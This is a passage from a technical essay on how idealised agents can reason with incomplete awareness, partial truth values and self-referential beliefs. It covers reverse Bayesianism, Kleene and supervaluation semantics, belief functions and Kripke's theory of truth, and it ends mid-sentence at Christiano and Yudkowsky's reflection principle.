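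A common remedy is to include a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. To update by Bayes's rule, the agent then needs to know how probable the evidence is under theories that it has not thought of. Suppose two theories have prior probability 0.4 each and the catch-all has 0.2. An experiment gives a result that has probability 0.6 under one theory and 0.2 under the other. If the result has an unknown probability $q$ under the catch-all, the better theory's new probability is

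$$\frac{0.24}{0.24+0.08+0.2q},$$

which can be anything from 0.46 to 0.75. The agent does know that this theory is now three times as probable as its rival, whatever $q$ is. Romanovskiy argues against giving the catch-all a definite prior or a definite probability for the evidence, and favours a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that leaves both indefinite. This solves the problem by giving up some of the precise numbers.

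Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, let the set of states grow instead. They define a state as an assignment of one consequence to every available act. With two acts and two consequences there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, as Europeans did when syphilis arrived, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. Karni and Vierø keep the standard axioms of expected utility at each stage and add conditions linking the agent's preferences before and after a discovery. They prove that for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that the agent considered possible, a newly discovered consequence leaves the ratio of probabilities unchanged:

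$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(s')}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(s')}.$$

When the discovery is a new act, the same holds for the events into which the old states have turned.

Suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, then discovers a third. If it gives the new state 0.1, the old ones fall to 0.6 and 0.3. If it gives the new state 0.7, they fall to 0.2 and 0.1. Reverse Bayesianism permits both. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory doesn't determine an agent's prior either. That is fair, but a Bayesian needs to choose a prior only once, while their agent needs a new judgement after every discovery.

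The ratios are also open to doubt. Suppose a detective considers the butler and the gardener equally likely to be the thief, and then realises that the thief could have used a cellar hatch to which only the gardener has a key. The detective had always known about the key but had never thought of the hatch. It seems reasonable to suspect the gardener more now, but reverse Bayesianism requires the two to remain equally likely. Romanovskiy builds on a counterexample by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson and concludes that the rule has exceptions but can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since relaxed the theory so that a discovery can rule out states that had seemed possible.

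Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, finds a different weakness. Suppose an agent has 90 percent confidence in a prior that makes two states equally likely and 10 percent in a second prior that makes the first state twice as likely as the other, and always acts on the prior it trusts most. After a discovery, the first prior could be extended in ten ways, with 9 percent confidence in each, and the second in only one, with 10 percent. The agent now switches to the second prior, though it has learned nothing about the old states. But the switch depends on the agent acting on a single prior. If it averaged over all of them, its probability for the first state relative to the second would be about 0.52 both before and after the discovery.

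### Is a coarse probability a credal set in disguise?

A precise probability on a coarse algebra fits many distributions on a finer one. Take an agent facing Ellsberg's urn that can distinguish only red from not red, and gives them 1/3 and 2/3. The distributions over red, blue and yellow that agree with these numbers are exactly the credal set for the urn. Similarly, an agent that is certain that every second bit repeats the one before, and has no other propositions about the bits, agrees with exactly the measures in Kosoy's incomplete model. For any finer proposition $B$, the range of probabilities that the coarse ones allow runs from

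$$\max\{P(A): A\text{ implies }B\}\quad\text{to}\quad\min\{P(A): B\text{ implies }A\},$$

where $A$ ranges over the propositions of a finite coarse algebra. For blue, this gives 0 to 2/3.

So the coarse probability and this credal set contain the same information about the world. When an agent with coarse beliefs becomes aware of a distinction within its old states, reverse Bayesianism requires it to pick a member of the set but does not determine which one. Some credal sets, however, contain information that no coarse algebra can express. For a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75, an algebra either includes "heads" with an exact probability or omits it and allows any probability from 0 to 1.

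Once a question has come up, Jeffrey's agent and a credal agent differ in more than their decision rules. Jeffrey's agent must have a complete ranking of its propositions. Suppose that it values money in proportion to the amount, and that holding a ticket doesn't affect the draw. Before it knows what a certain ticket is for, it values the ticket at 30 cents. When it learns that the ticket pays a dollar if blue is drawn, the averaging formula requires it to give blue a probability of 0.3 or to change its valuation. Either way, it ends up with a single probability for blue. A credal agent can fully understand the question and still keep its whole range of probabilities. Karni and Vierø report a result by Asen Kochov in which an agent that knows its list of possibilities is incomplete ends up with a set of priors, like a credal agent's.

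Jeffrey's framework therefore lets an agent leave open only the questions it has not formulated, while a credal set also lets it leave open questions it has formulated. This is a serious limitation of Jeffrey's framework for an agent watching a sequence with free bits, because "will the next bit be a 1?" is an obvious question to ask. A coarse algebra can still help if the agent sticks to it. In the earlier example of a hundred matching pairs, the evidence favoured the rival hypothesis by 74 to 1 because the agent scored both hypotheses on every bit. If its propositions cover only whether the two bits of each pair match, the copying hypothesis gives each match a probability of 1 and the rival gives it 0.82. A hundred matches then favour copying by about 400 million to 1. But the agent has seen the bits themselves, and the framework has no rule requiring it to ignore them.

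A logical inductor can give both a sentence and its negation a price of zero. No distribution over complete worlds agrees with these prices, so the matching credal set is empty. The agent has exact beliefs that contradict each other, rather than suspended judgement about which world is actual. It needs more computing time to find where they conflict.

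## What do partial logics and situation semantics use instead of possible worlds?

Partial logics evaluate sentences at partial descriptions instead of complete worlds. An agent can therefore formulate "bit 7 is 1" and still leave the sentence without a truth value, whereas in Jeffrey's framework an agent can leave a question open only by never asking it. Because sentences can lack truth values, logicians need rules for evaluating compound sentences that contain them.

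### Truth tables with gaps

The best-known rules come from the American logician Stephen Kleene, who proposed them in 1938 with computations in mind that may never finish. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024), in *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, state the conditions for truth and falsity separately. "Not $p$" is true if $p$ is false, and false if $p$ is true. "$p$ and $q$" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one is false. "$p$ or $q$" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both are false. In Belnap–Dunn logic, a sentence can also be both true and false. If we exclude that case, the same rules give Kleene's "strong" tables, in which the order of $p$ and $q$ makes no difference:

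| $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ | $p$ or $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | gap | gap | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| gap | gap | gap | gap |
| gap | false | false | gap |
| false | false | false | false |

If a sentence has no truth value, its negation has none either. A computer that has found $p$ to be false can report that "$p$ and $q$" is false, even if its computation for $q$ runs forever.

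One partial model extends another if it keeps all of the other's truth values, and it may also fill some of the gaps. This orders the models by how much information they contain. Kleene's rules are *persistent*, meaning that a sentence true or false in a model keeps that value in every extension. For example, if $p$ is true and $q$ is a gap, "$p$ or $q$" is true and stays true whichever way we fill the gap. The same holds for every "true" and "false" in the table, so it also holds for longer sentences built from these connectives. Saul Kripke's theory of truth for self-referential sentences relies on this property. Persistence also limits what the language can express. The sentence "it is unsettled whether $p$" would be true while $p$ is a gap and false once $p$ has a value, so no combination of "and", "or" and "not" can have that meaning.

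Kleene's rules handle the copying example badly. "Bit 8 equals bit 7" means "both bits are 1, or neither is". Before the bits arrive, neither half of this sentence has a truth value, so the whole sentence has none either. The example assumes that the agent knows the rule without knowing the bits, but under Kleene's tables the rule is true of a pair only after the agent knows both bits.

### Truth in every completion

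The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a different rule in 1966, called *supervaluation*. A completion of a partial model fills all its gaps. Supervaluation makes a sentence true if it is true in every admissible completion, false if it is false in every one, and a gap otherwise. If the agent admits only completions that obey the copying rule, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Sentence, before bits 7 to 9 arrive | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation |
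|---|---|---|
| Bit 7 is 1 | gap | gap |
| Bit 7 is 1 or bit 7 is not 1 | gap | true |
| Bit 7 is 1 or bit 9 is 1 | gap | gap |
| Bit 8 equals bit 7 | gap | true |

Supervaluation is persistent as well, because new information only removes completions. It also keeps every law of classical logic, including "$p$ or not $p$". But the truth value of a compound sentence no longer depends only on the values of its parts. For example, the sentences in the second and third rows of the table both join two gaps with "or", but only the one in the second row is true.

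Supervaluation can also take much more computation. Kleene's tables need one pass through the sentence, while supervaluation may have to check about a billion completions if there are thirty gaps. The completions are complete worlds, at least for the sentences in the language, so a Bayesian can fairly say that a partial model under supervaluation is just a set of worlds, which Savage called an event.

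### Classical logic without complete points

In 1981 the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone devised *possibility semantics*, which keeps classical logic but does not require complete worlds. Its points, called possibilities, may leave questions open, and one possibility *refines* another if it settles everything the other does in the same way. Humberstone required persistence, meaning that a sentence true or false at a possibility stays so at every refinement, because a more exact description "should not reverse truth values, but only reduce indeterminacies" (quoted in *Algebraic Semantics for Relative Truth, Awareness, and Possibility*, 2019). He also required that if a possibility leaves a simple sentence open, some refinement makes the sentence true and another makes it false.

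In *Possibility Semantics*, Holliday (2024) derives the rules for compound sentences from a few principles about truth and refinement. Every possibility counts as a refinement of itself. A possibility makes "not $p$" true if none of its refinements makes $p$ true. It makes "$p$ or $q$" true if each of its refinements has a further refinement that makes $p$ true or makes $q$ true. Suppose a possibility leaves bit 7 open. However we refine it, we can refine it again until bit 7 has a value, so the original possibility already makes "bit 7 is 1 or bit 7 is not 1" true. Holliday's own example is a possibility that settles that a particle is spin up or spin down without settling which.

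If every possibility has a complete refinement, a theorem of Holliday's implies that this agrees with supervaluation. But there may be no complete refinements. For example, the possibilities could be all finite strings of bits, where a longer string refines any string it begins with. Each string fixes only finitely many bits, and we can always add another, so no string has a complete refinement.

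Leaving out complete worlds affects sentences about the infinite future. One example is the endless sentence "bit 1 is 1, or bit 2 is 1, or bit 3 is 1, ...". Any finite string can be continued with a 1, so by Holliday's rule this sentence is true before any bits have arrived. Only the infinite sequence of zeros could make it false, and that sequence is not among the possibilities. An agent whose possibilities are finite strings therefore cannot consider it possible that it will never press Demski's button. We could add a possibility in which every bit is 0, but if only the bits matter, this is a complete world.

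Possibilities have some advantages over worlds for finite sentences. Recovering worlds from an arbitrary algebra of propositions, as Marshall Stone did, requires a weak form of the axiom of choice. Holliday can instead use the non-contradictory propositions as possibilities, so those in Jeffrey's theory could already serve as possibilities. *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic* (2025) describes earlier work by Holliday in which a single finite formula specifies each possibility. A small agent can store such a formula, though usually not a complete world.

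### Scenes and situations

Jon Barwise and John Perry started from language and perception. In *Situations and Attitudes* (1983), they argued that people use information about limited parts of the world to talk about other parts. A theory of meaning, they argued, should therefore begin with these limited parts, or situations, such as a barn at eight in the morning.

Situation theory, the mathematical side of their work, breaks information into units called *infons*. An infon lists a relation, the things it relates, a time or place, and a 1 or 0 for whether the relation holds:

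$$\langle \text{feeds},\ \text{Meryl},\ \text{the animals},\ \text{8 a.m.},\ 1\rangle.$$

A situation *supports* an infon if the infon correctly describes part of it. A situation may support neither an infon nor its opposite, which is the same infon with a 0 at the end.

*Constraints* connect types of situation. For example, "smoke means fire" is the constraint that if there is a situation with smoke, there is also a situation with fire, perhaps a different one. The copying rule fits this form. If there is a situation in which the device receives a 1, there is one in which it outputs a 1, and likewise for 0. An agent can accept this constraint without any view about the free bits. Constraints can also be laws of nature or social conventions, and many hold only in normal conditions.

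Barwise used perception reports to show why truth in a scene differs from truth in a world. Suppose Beryl saw Meryl feed the animals while Sam was in another town. "Meryl fed the animals" is true in exactly the same worlds as "Meryl fed the animals, and Sam sneezed or did not sneeze". If what Beryl saw were a set of worlds, she would also have seen Sam sneeze or not sneeze. On Barwise's account, she saw a scene that supports an infon about Meryl but none about Sam. Her seeing the scene still implies that Meryl fed the animals, because the scene is part of the actual world.

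Persistence is harder to guarantee here than in Kleene's logic. "Every animal has eaten" may be true in the barn but false on the farm as a whole, because a larger situation can contain more animals. The sentence persists only if we fix the animals it is about.

The linguist James Higginbotham replied that perception reports do not require a new semantics. In his analysis, Beryl saw an event, which was Meryl feeding the animals, and a theory of complete worlds can include events. Angelika Kratzer later treated situations as parts of possible worlds, and her version has influenced linguistics more than the original situation semantics. So the report about Beryl is good evidence that a semantics needs something smaller than a world, but it doesn't show that the semantics must exclude worlds.

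### What an agent has to believe

The case for partial points is stronger for belief. In the standard account, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. If $p$ logically implies $q$, then $q$ is true in every world where $p$ is, so an agent that believes $p$ must also believe $q$. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. The same problem makes a Bayesian certain of every theorem, but it arises even without probabilities.

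*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) separates what an agent actually believes from what follows from its beliefs. The agent's state of belief is a set of situations, each of which may make a sentence true, false, neither or both. The agent *explicitly* believes a sentence if every situation in the set makes it true. The agent *implicitly* believes a sentence if that sentence is true in every complete world that fits at least one of those situations, so implicit belief is still logically omniscient.

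Explicit belief is closed under only some logical inferences. An agent believes "$p$ and $q$" exactly when it believes both $p$ and $q$. If it believes $p$, it also believes "$p$ or $q$" for any $q$. It can also rearrange sentences in the usual ways, for example from "not both" to "at least one is not". But it doesn't have to believe "$p$ or not $p$", since a situation may not settle whether $p$ is true. It can also believe a contradiction without believing everything else.

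This makes explicit beliefs quick to check. Suppose we write the agent's beliefs and a new sentence as clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins simple sentences or their negations by "or". The new sentence follows exactly when each of its clauses contains all the parts of some clause the agent already believes. A computer can check this in time proportional to the product of the two lengths. For ordinary logical consequence, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

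The agent also loses a basic form of inference. Suppose it believes "bit 7 is 1" and "bit 7 is not 1, or bit 8 is 1". It need not explicitly believe that bit 8 is 1, because its set may contain a situation that makes "bit 7 is 1" both true and false and gives bit 8 no value. Its beliefs imply only that bit 8 is 1 or bit 7 both is and isn't 1. So an agent could believe the copying rule, see bit 7, and still not explicitly predict bit 8. Levesque's logic describes the agent's beliefs before it makes such inferences, so a theory of the agent would also have to specify which ones it goes on to make.

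We could restore the inference by allowing situations to have gaps but not contradictions. If "bit 7 is 1" is true and not also false, the second belief can be true only if bit 8 is 1. But this restriction brings back most of the original problem. By persistence, any situation that makes all the agent's beliefs true can be extended to a complete world where they are still true. So if the beliefs contradict each other, even in a deeply hidden way, no such situation exists and the agent believes every sentence. To avoid this, the agent would have to detect every hidden contradiction, which is as hard as reasoning in ordinary logic. Levesque's theory avoids the problem mainly by allowing situations that contain contradictions, although they seem to be its strangest part.

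Even his agent believes "$p$ or $q$" whenever it believes $p$, including when $q$ is about something it has never heard of. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern later dealt with this by giving each agent a list of sentences it is aware of, and counting an implicit belief as explicit only if it is on the list. This can block any unwanted belief, but the logic doesn't explain why a sentence is on the list.

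### Putting probabilities on partial descriptions

None of these logics contains probabilities or utilities, so they can't tell an agent whether to take an umbrella. One way to add probabilities is to distribute them over partial descriptions instead of complete worlds. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed this idea as the theory of *belief functions*. An agent gives each set of worlds $B$ a *mass* $m(B)$, which measures the evidence that points to $B$ and nothing more specific. The masses sum to one. The *belief* in an event $A$ adds up the evidence that implies $A$, while its *plausibility* adds up the evidence compatible with $A$:

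$$\mathrm{bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B),\qquad \mathrm{pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}m(B).$$

In Ellsberg's urn, the agent gives mass 1/3 to "red" and 2/3 to "blue or yellow", without dividing the 2/3 between blue and yellow. Blue then has belief 0 and plausibility 2/3, the same range that the credal set gave. Every belief function corresponds to a credal set in this way, though some credal sets have no matching belief function.

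Shafer's theory combines independent pieces of evidence with Dempster's rule, which multiplies their masses, discards contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, test the rule on two doctors who disagree about which of three diseases a patient has. The first assigns a mass of 0.9 to disease $a$ and 0.1 to $b$, and rules out $c$. The second assigns 0.9 to $c$ and 0.1 to $b$, and rules out $a$. The only combination that isn't contradictory is both doctors saying $b$, which has a mass of 0.01. Rescaling raises that mass to 1, so the rule makes it certain that the patient has $b$, which both doctors thought unlikely.

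That conclusion is correct if both doctors are infallible. If they aren't, Bílková and colleagues suggest combining the evidence in Belnap–Dunn logic, which keeps the contradictions. The pair "$a$ and $c$" then keeps its mass of 0.81, and the belief in each of $a$ and $c$ is 0.9, compared with 0.19 for $b$. The agent can see that its sources conflict and might ask a third doctor.

An agent can also deal with the conflict by allowing for mistakes. If each doctor's opinion has a one-in-five chance of being worthless, the agent can move 0.2 of each doctor's mass to "any of the three". Dempster's original rule then gives $a$ and $c$ about 0.39 each and $b$ about 0.10, and leaves 0.11 on "any of the three". A Bayesian would make the same kind of allowance. Contradictory masses are more useful when the agent has no idea how reliable its sources are.

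*Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) puts an ordinary probability distribution on states that may have gaps or contradictions. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the states that make it true. Suppose an agent trusts ten weather reports equally. Two say only that it will rain, five say only that it will stay dry, two don't mention rain, and one contradicts itself by saying both.

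| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.3 |
| It will not rain | 0.6 |
| It will rain or it will not rain | 0.8 |
| It will rain and it will not rain | 0.1 |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.9, because two silent reports lower the total and one contradictory report raises it. To separate these effects, Klein and colleagues also give each sentence four numbers, for pure belief, pure disbelief, uncertainty and conflict. For rain, these are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

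*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) adds an operator that marks the information about a sentence as reliable. If an agent is certain that this mark applies, the probabilities of the sentence and its negation again add up to one. The paper's example is a mathematical conjecture, which an agent knows to be either true or false without knowing which.

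In Klein and colleagues' framework, the agent has a partial description of the weather but a complete description of each possible state of its evidence. A Bayesian can treat those evidence states as the complete worlds of a different small world. They also outnumber the complete descriptions of the weather. Ten simple sentences have $2^{10}=1024$ complete assignments of true and false, but $4^{10}$, or about a million, if each can also be neither or both. Listing all these states therefore saves a small agent nothing, but using a belief function can save something if the agent's evidence gives mass to only a few sets.

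### From evidence to an umbrella

The agent with ten reports still has to decide whether to take an umbrella on its walk. As before, a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, a wet one 0, and any walk with an umbrella 6. It will not both rain and stay dry, so suppose the agent treats the contradictory report as if it gave no information about the weather. The masses are then 0.2 for rain, 0.5 for dry weather and 0.3 for "either". Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value between 5 and 8, depending on how the agent divides the 0.3 between rain and dry weather.

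Denœux (2018) notes in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that Shafer's 1976 book did not cover decisions, and reviews the many rules proposed since. A maximin agent assumes the worst division, gets 5, and takes the umbrella. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) describes another approach, Philippe Smets's *pignistic transform*, named after the Latin word for a wager. The transform divides each mass equally among the worlds in its set, and the agent then maximises expected utility. Rain gets a probability of 0.35, so leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 6.5, and the agent leaves it.

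The result of equal division depends on how finely the agent describes the world. Denœux illustrates this with an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur and gives them equal weight. If the investor splits one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, the best stock changes, although life on Mars doesn't affect the payoffs. The umbrella decision can change in the same way. If the agent distinguishes drizzle, showers and storms, "either" covers four worlds, three of them wet. The probability of rain is then 0.425, leaving the umbrella is worth only 5.75, and the agent takes it. A maximin agent takes the umbrella under both descriptions, because its worst case assigns all of the 0.3 to rain however many kinds of rain there are.

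## Which approach copes with statements and beliefs that refer to themselves?

In 1975 Saul Kripke used Kleene's truth-value gaps for sentences that refer to themselves, such as the Liar:

> $L$: $L$ is not true.

If $L$ is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. *Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) derives the contradiction and lists the places where one could block it. One could restrict the inference from a sentence to the claim that it is true, or the reverse inference. One could also give up the law that $L$ is either true or not true, or accept the contradiction. It is hard to deny that $L$ exists, since anyone can construct such a sentence in a language with a truth predicate and some elementary arithmetic.

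### Building truth in stages

Kripke avoids the contradiction by leaving $L$ without a truth value. He starts by giving no sentence a truth value, then evaluates all the sentences repeatedly. At each stage, "$A$ is true" gets the value that $A$ had at the previous stage, and Kleene's strong truth tables determine the values of compound sentences.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
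|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: 1 + 1 = 2 | gap | true | true | true |
| $B$: $A$ is true | gap | gap | true | true |
| $C$: $B$ is true | gap | gap | gap | true |
| $A$ or $L$ | gap | true | true | true |
| $L$: $L$ is not true | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| $L$ or not $L$ | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| $K$: $K$ is true | gap | gap | gap | gap |

Kleene's rules are persistent, so a later stage can fill a gap but never reverses a value. The process therefore ends, although it can take infinitely many stages. For example, "$A$, $B$, $C$ and all later sentences of this kind are true" gets its value only after every finite stage. The process ends at a *fixed point*, where another round of evaluation changes nothing and every sentence has the same status as the claim that it is true. $L$ never gets a value, because it could get one at any stage only if it already had one at the stage before.

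This is the least fixed point, since Kripke started with no sentences counted as true or false. If we start by counting $K$ as true, or as false, we reach other fixed points in which $K$ keeps that value. No consistent fixed point gives $L$ a value.

When $L$ is a gap, Kleene's tables make "$L$ or not $L$" and "if $L$, then $L$" gaps too, while supervaluation makes both true. Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, calls the difficulty of adding conditionals, and quantifiers such as "every" and "most", an important limitation of Kripke's theory. In his own version, a conditional is true in a partial model if it is true in all the available partial models compatible with that one, so he never needs to fill every gap.

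### Liars about limited situations

Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy applied situation theory to the paradox in *The Liar* (1987). On their account, every statement is about some situation, and it is true if that situation supports the infon that the speaker attributes to it. Someone who utters the Liar about a situation $s$ makes the following statement:

$$f_s:\quad s \text{ supports } \langle \text{true},\ f_s,\ 0\rangle.$$

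Ordinary set theory does not allow a statement to be one of its own parts, so they used Peter Aczel's set theory, in which a set can contain itself.

Suppose $f_s$ is true. Then $s$ supports the infon that $f_s$ is not true, and since $s$ is part of the actual world, the infon is correct. This is a contradiction, so $f_s$ is not true. That is a fact about the world, but it must lie outside $s$, because if $s$ supported it, $f_s$ would be true.

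The Liar is therefore false, with no truth-value gap, and the situation $s$ leaves out the fact that it is false. A speaker who has followed the argument can then talk about a larger situation $s'$ that includes this fact, and can truly say of $s'$ that $f_s$ is not true. If the speaker utters the Liar again about $s'$, this makes a new statement $f_{s'}$, which is also false, and $s'$ leaves out the fact that it is false. Every situation therefore leaves out at least one fact, so none is a complete world.

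### Revenge

Both theories run into trouble when a speaker uses a theory's own vocabulary to build a new Liar sentence, which philosophers call the *revenge problem*. For Kripke's theory, the new sentence is "This sentence is false or has a truth-value gap." If it has a gap, it seems to be true. Kripke's language can't contain "has a truth-value gap", since that phrase would destroy persistence, just as "it is unsettled whether" would. But Kripke needs the phrase to explain his theory, so he has to use a richer language that the theory doesn't cover.

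A related problem arises inside the theory. Campbell-Moore (2015) explains in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that logicians often finish Kripke's construction by "closing off" the model, which means counting every sentence with a gap as not true. This restores classical logic, but $L$, which is the sentence "$L$ is not true", then holds in the finished model even though the model does not count it as true.

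For Barwise and Etchemendy, the new statement is "This statement is not true in any situation." If a speaker could talk about all situations together, the totality would be a situation that leaves nothing out, and the argument about $f_s$ would produce a contradiction. They must therefore deny that anyone can make a statement about everything. But "every situation leaves out a fact" looks like such a statement. One can also accept this limit on what speakers can talk about and still hold that the world itself is complete.

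### A credence that undermines itself

An agent's *credence* in a sentence is its degree of belief in it. Consider the sentence

> $D$: The agent's credence in $D$ is below 1/2.

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives an everyday version adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2.

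Suppose an agent obeys the laws of probability and always knows its own credences. Let $D$ be the statement that the agent's credence in $D$ is below 1/2. If its credence in $D$ is below 1/2, the agent is certain of this, so its credence in $D$ must be 1. If its credence in $D$ is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain that $D$ is false, so its credence in $D$ must be 0. No number from 0 to 1 meets both conditions.

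The jump at 1/2 causes the problem. In Greaves's original example, which Bowen (2021) describes in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Alice's chance of promotion is $1-x$ if her credence is $x$. A credence of 1/2 then matches the chance, just as the traffic forecast of 0.6 came true.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued that a rational agent in Alice's position should never come to believe that her promotion depends on her credence in this way. Campbell-Moore replies that this does not help with $D$, because arithmetic proves that $D$ is true exactly if the agent's credence in it is below 1/2, and an agent that is certain of arithmetic has to believe this equivalence. We also cannot exclude such sentences by their form. In another of her examples, Smith, a candidate for prime minister, declares low credence in everything the next prime minister says that day. Smith then wins the election,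 so the remark also applies to itself.

### Caie's case for incoherence

Caie argued in 2013 that a rational agent may have to violate the laws of probability here. The usual argument for obeying them is that, for any credences that violate these laws, some credences that obey them are more accurate however the world turns out. Accuracy here means closeness to the truth, measured by average squared distance, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. But an agent's credence in $D$ affects whether $D$ is true, so Caie measured the accuracy of each set of credences only in the world that would be actual if the agent had them.

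| Credence in $D$ | Credence in not-$D$ | $D$ is then | Score | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 1 | yes |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.260 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 | yes |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.130 | no |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.125 | no |

The lowest possible inaccuracy is 0.125, which the agent gets with a credence of 1/2 in $D$ and 1 in its negation. These credences add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent. The best coherent credences are 1/2 in each, which give an inaccuracy of 0.25.

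Campbell-Moore objects that this way of scoring leads to much stranger requirements, which can include negative credences, different credences in equivalent sentences, and mistaken beliefs about one's own credences. Its recommendations also depend on the choice of scoring rule. In this example, if we add "my credence in $D$ is below 1/2" to the list, the agent scores best by giving that sentence a credence of 0 while keeping a credence of 1/2 in $D$, although arithmetic proves that the two sentences are equivalent.

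An agent with Caie's recommended credences can also see that its credence in $D$ is not below 1/2, which gives it conclusive evidence that $D$ is false. It keeps a credence of 1/2 only because lowering it would make $D$ true. This looks more like choosing a credence for its good consequences than responding reasonably to evidence. Caie himself later found problems with judging beliefs by their consequences. In a 2018 chapter summarised on PhilPeople, he argues that maximising expected epistemic utility often makes every credence rational, makes none rational, or fails to determine which are, roughly because an agent's credences often don't account for how the truth depends on what it believes.

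Betting gives no better guidance. Suppose a bookmaker knows the agent's credence $c$ in $D$, and the agent will buy or sell, at a price of $c$ dollars, a ticket that pays a dollar if $D$ is true. If $c$ is at least 1/2, $D$ is false, so the bookmaker sells the agent a worthless ticket. If $c$ is below 1/2, $D$ is true, so the bookmaker buys a winning ticket from the agent. Either way, the agent loses at least 50 cents. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent should not bet with its credences in this case.

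### Ranges and sets of credences

In her 2015 paper, Campbell-Moore extends Kripke's construction to credences. She starts with worlds that each settle all the ordinary facts, and the weights the agent gives them. She evaluates sentences about truth and credence in stages at each world. At any stage, the agent's credence in a sentence is at least the total weight of the worlds where the sentence is true, and at most one minus the total weight of the worlds where it is false. If a sentence is true in one of three equally weighted worlds, false in another and a gap in the third, its credence lies between 1/3 and 2/3. $D$ is a gap everywhere, so its credence can only be given as the range from 0 to 1.

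After completing the construction, Campbell-Moore closes off the model. The construction has not established that the agent's credence in $D$ is at least 1/2, so "the credence in $D$ is not at least 1/2" now holds. If the agent had to be certain of this, the paradox would return. She therefore restates the principle of self-knowledge so that it applies only if the claim about the agent's credence is true in Kripke's sense, which excludes gaps. The new principle is consistent and seems a fair reading of the original idea. A more serious drawback is that the agent's credence in "$D$ or not $D$" also ranges from 0 to 1.

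Caie had also proposed gaps in 2011, but in the facts about what the agent believes. Take the sentence "The agent does not believe this sentence." Suppose it has a gap and rational agents don't believe sentences with gaps. Then the agent does not believe it, which makes it true. To avoid this contradiction, there must also be a gap in the facts about whether the agent believes the sentence. He concludes that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the Liar should expect it to fail in the same way in descriptions of a rational agent's beliefs.

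Campbell-Moore proposes in her thesis that the agent hold a set of precise credences instead. Each credence $x$ in $D$ recommends another, namely the credence that someone would have after taking $x$ as the agent's credence and working out whether $D$ is true:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x<\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } x\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

No single credence recommends itself, but the set $\{0,1\}$ recommends exactly its own members, because 0 recommends 1 and 1 recommends 0. She calls such a set a stable state. Neither member is the agent's real credence, since neither recommends itself.

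In another example, from Caie, a basketball player is 90 percent sure that a free throw will succeed if and only if the player's credence in success is below 1/2, and 10 percent sure that it will succeed regardless. If that credence is below 1/2, it should be 1; otherwise it should be 0.1. The stable set is therefore $\{0.1,1\}$. Sentences that support themselves can have several stable sets. Suppose a yoga student can do a handstand if and only if the student's credence in success is at least 1/2. Then $\{0\}$, $\{1\}$ and $\{0,1\}$ are all stable, much as $K$ could be true, false or a gap.

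These sets are not credal sets in Levi's sense, because they are not convex. Campbell-Moore considers adding all the values between 0 and 1 for $D$, but decides against it because no credence recommends any of them.

Sets of credences have a revenge problem too. According to an observation credited to Jack Spencer, if the whole set is the agent's state of mind, an agent that knows itself should know the whole set. Such an agent has no stable set of credences for the sentence "The agent's set of credences in this sentence is not $\{1\}$." If the set is anything other than $\{1\}$, the agent knows that the sentence is true, so the set should be $\{1\}$. If the set is $\{1\}$, the agent knows that the sentence is false, so the set should be $\{0\}$. Bowen, who also recommends imprecise credences for sentences like $D$, answers that the agent should have an indeterminate attitude to the new sentence,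 which she represents with a set of sets. She accepts that a further sentence can be written about indeterminate attitudes, and she repeats the solution at each level. This is consistent, but the agent never reaches a kind of state that it can fully describe to itself.

### Precise credences with small errors

A Bayesian can instead give up the assumption that agents know their own credences exactly. Let $D$ be the statement that the agent's credence in $D$ is below 1/2. Suppose an agent with credence $c$ in $D$ believes that this credence is between $c-0.01$ and $c+0.01$, with all values equally likely. If $c$ is between 0.49 and 0.51, the agent's probability that its credence is below 1/2 is $(0.51-c)/0.02$. This should equal $c$, and it does if $c=1/2$. The agent then obeys the laws of probability and is unsure whether its credence is below 1/2. Giving up the assumption seems a small concession,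 because no physical agent could measure its own credence with perfect precision.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that the error can be arbitrarily small. Let $P$ be the agent's actual credences, and let $\mathbb{P}$ be the symbol for them in the agent's own language. Their *reflection principle* requires, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

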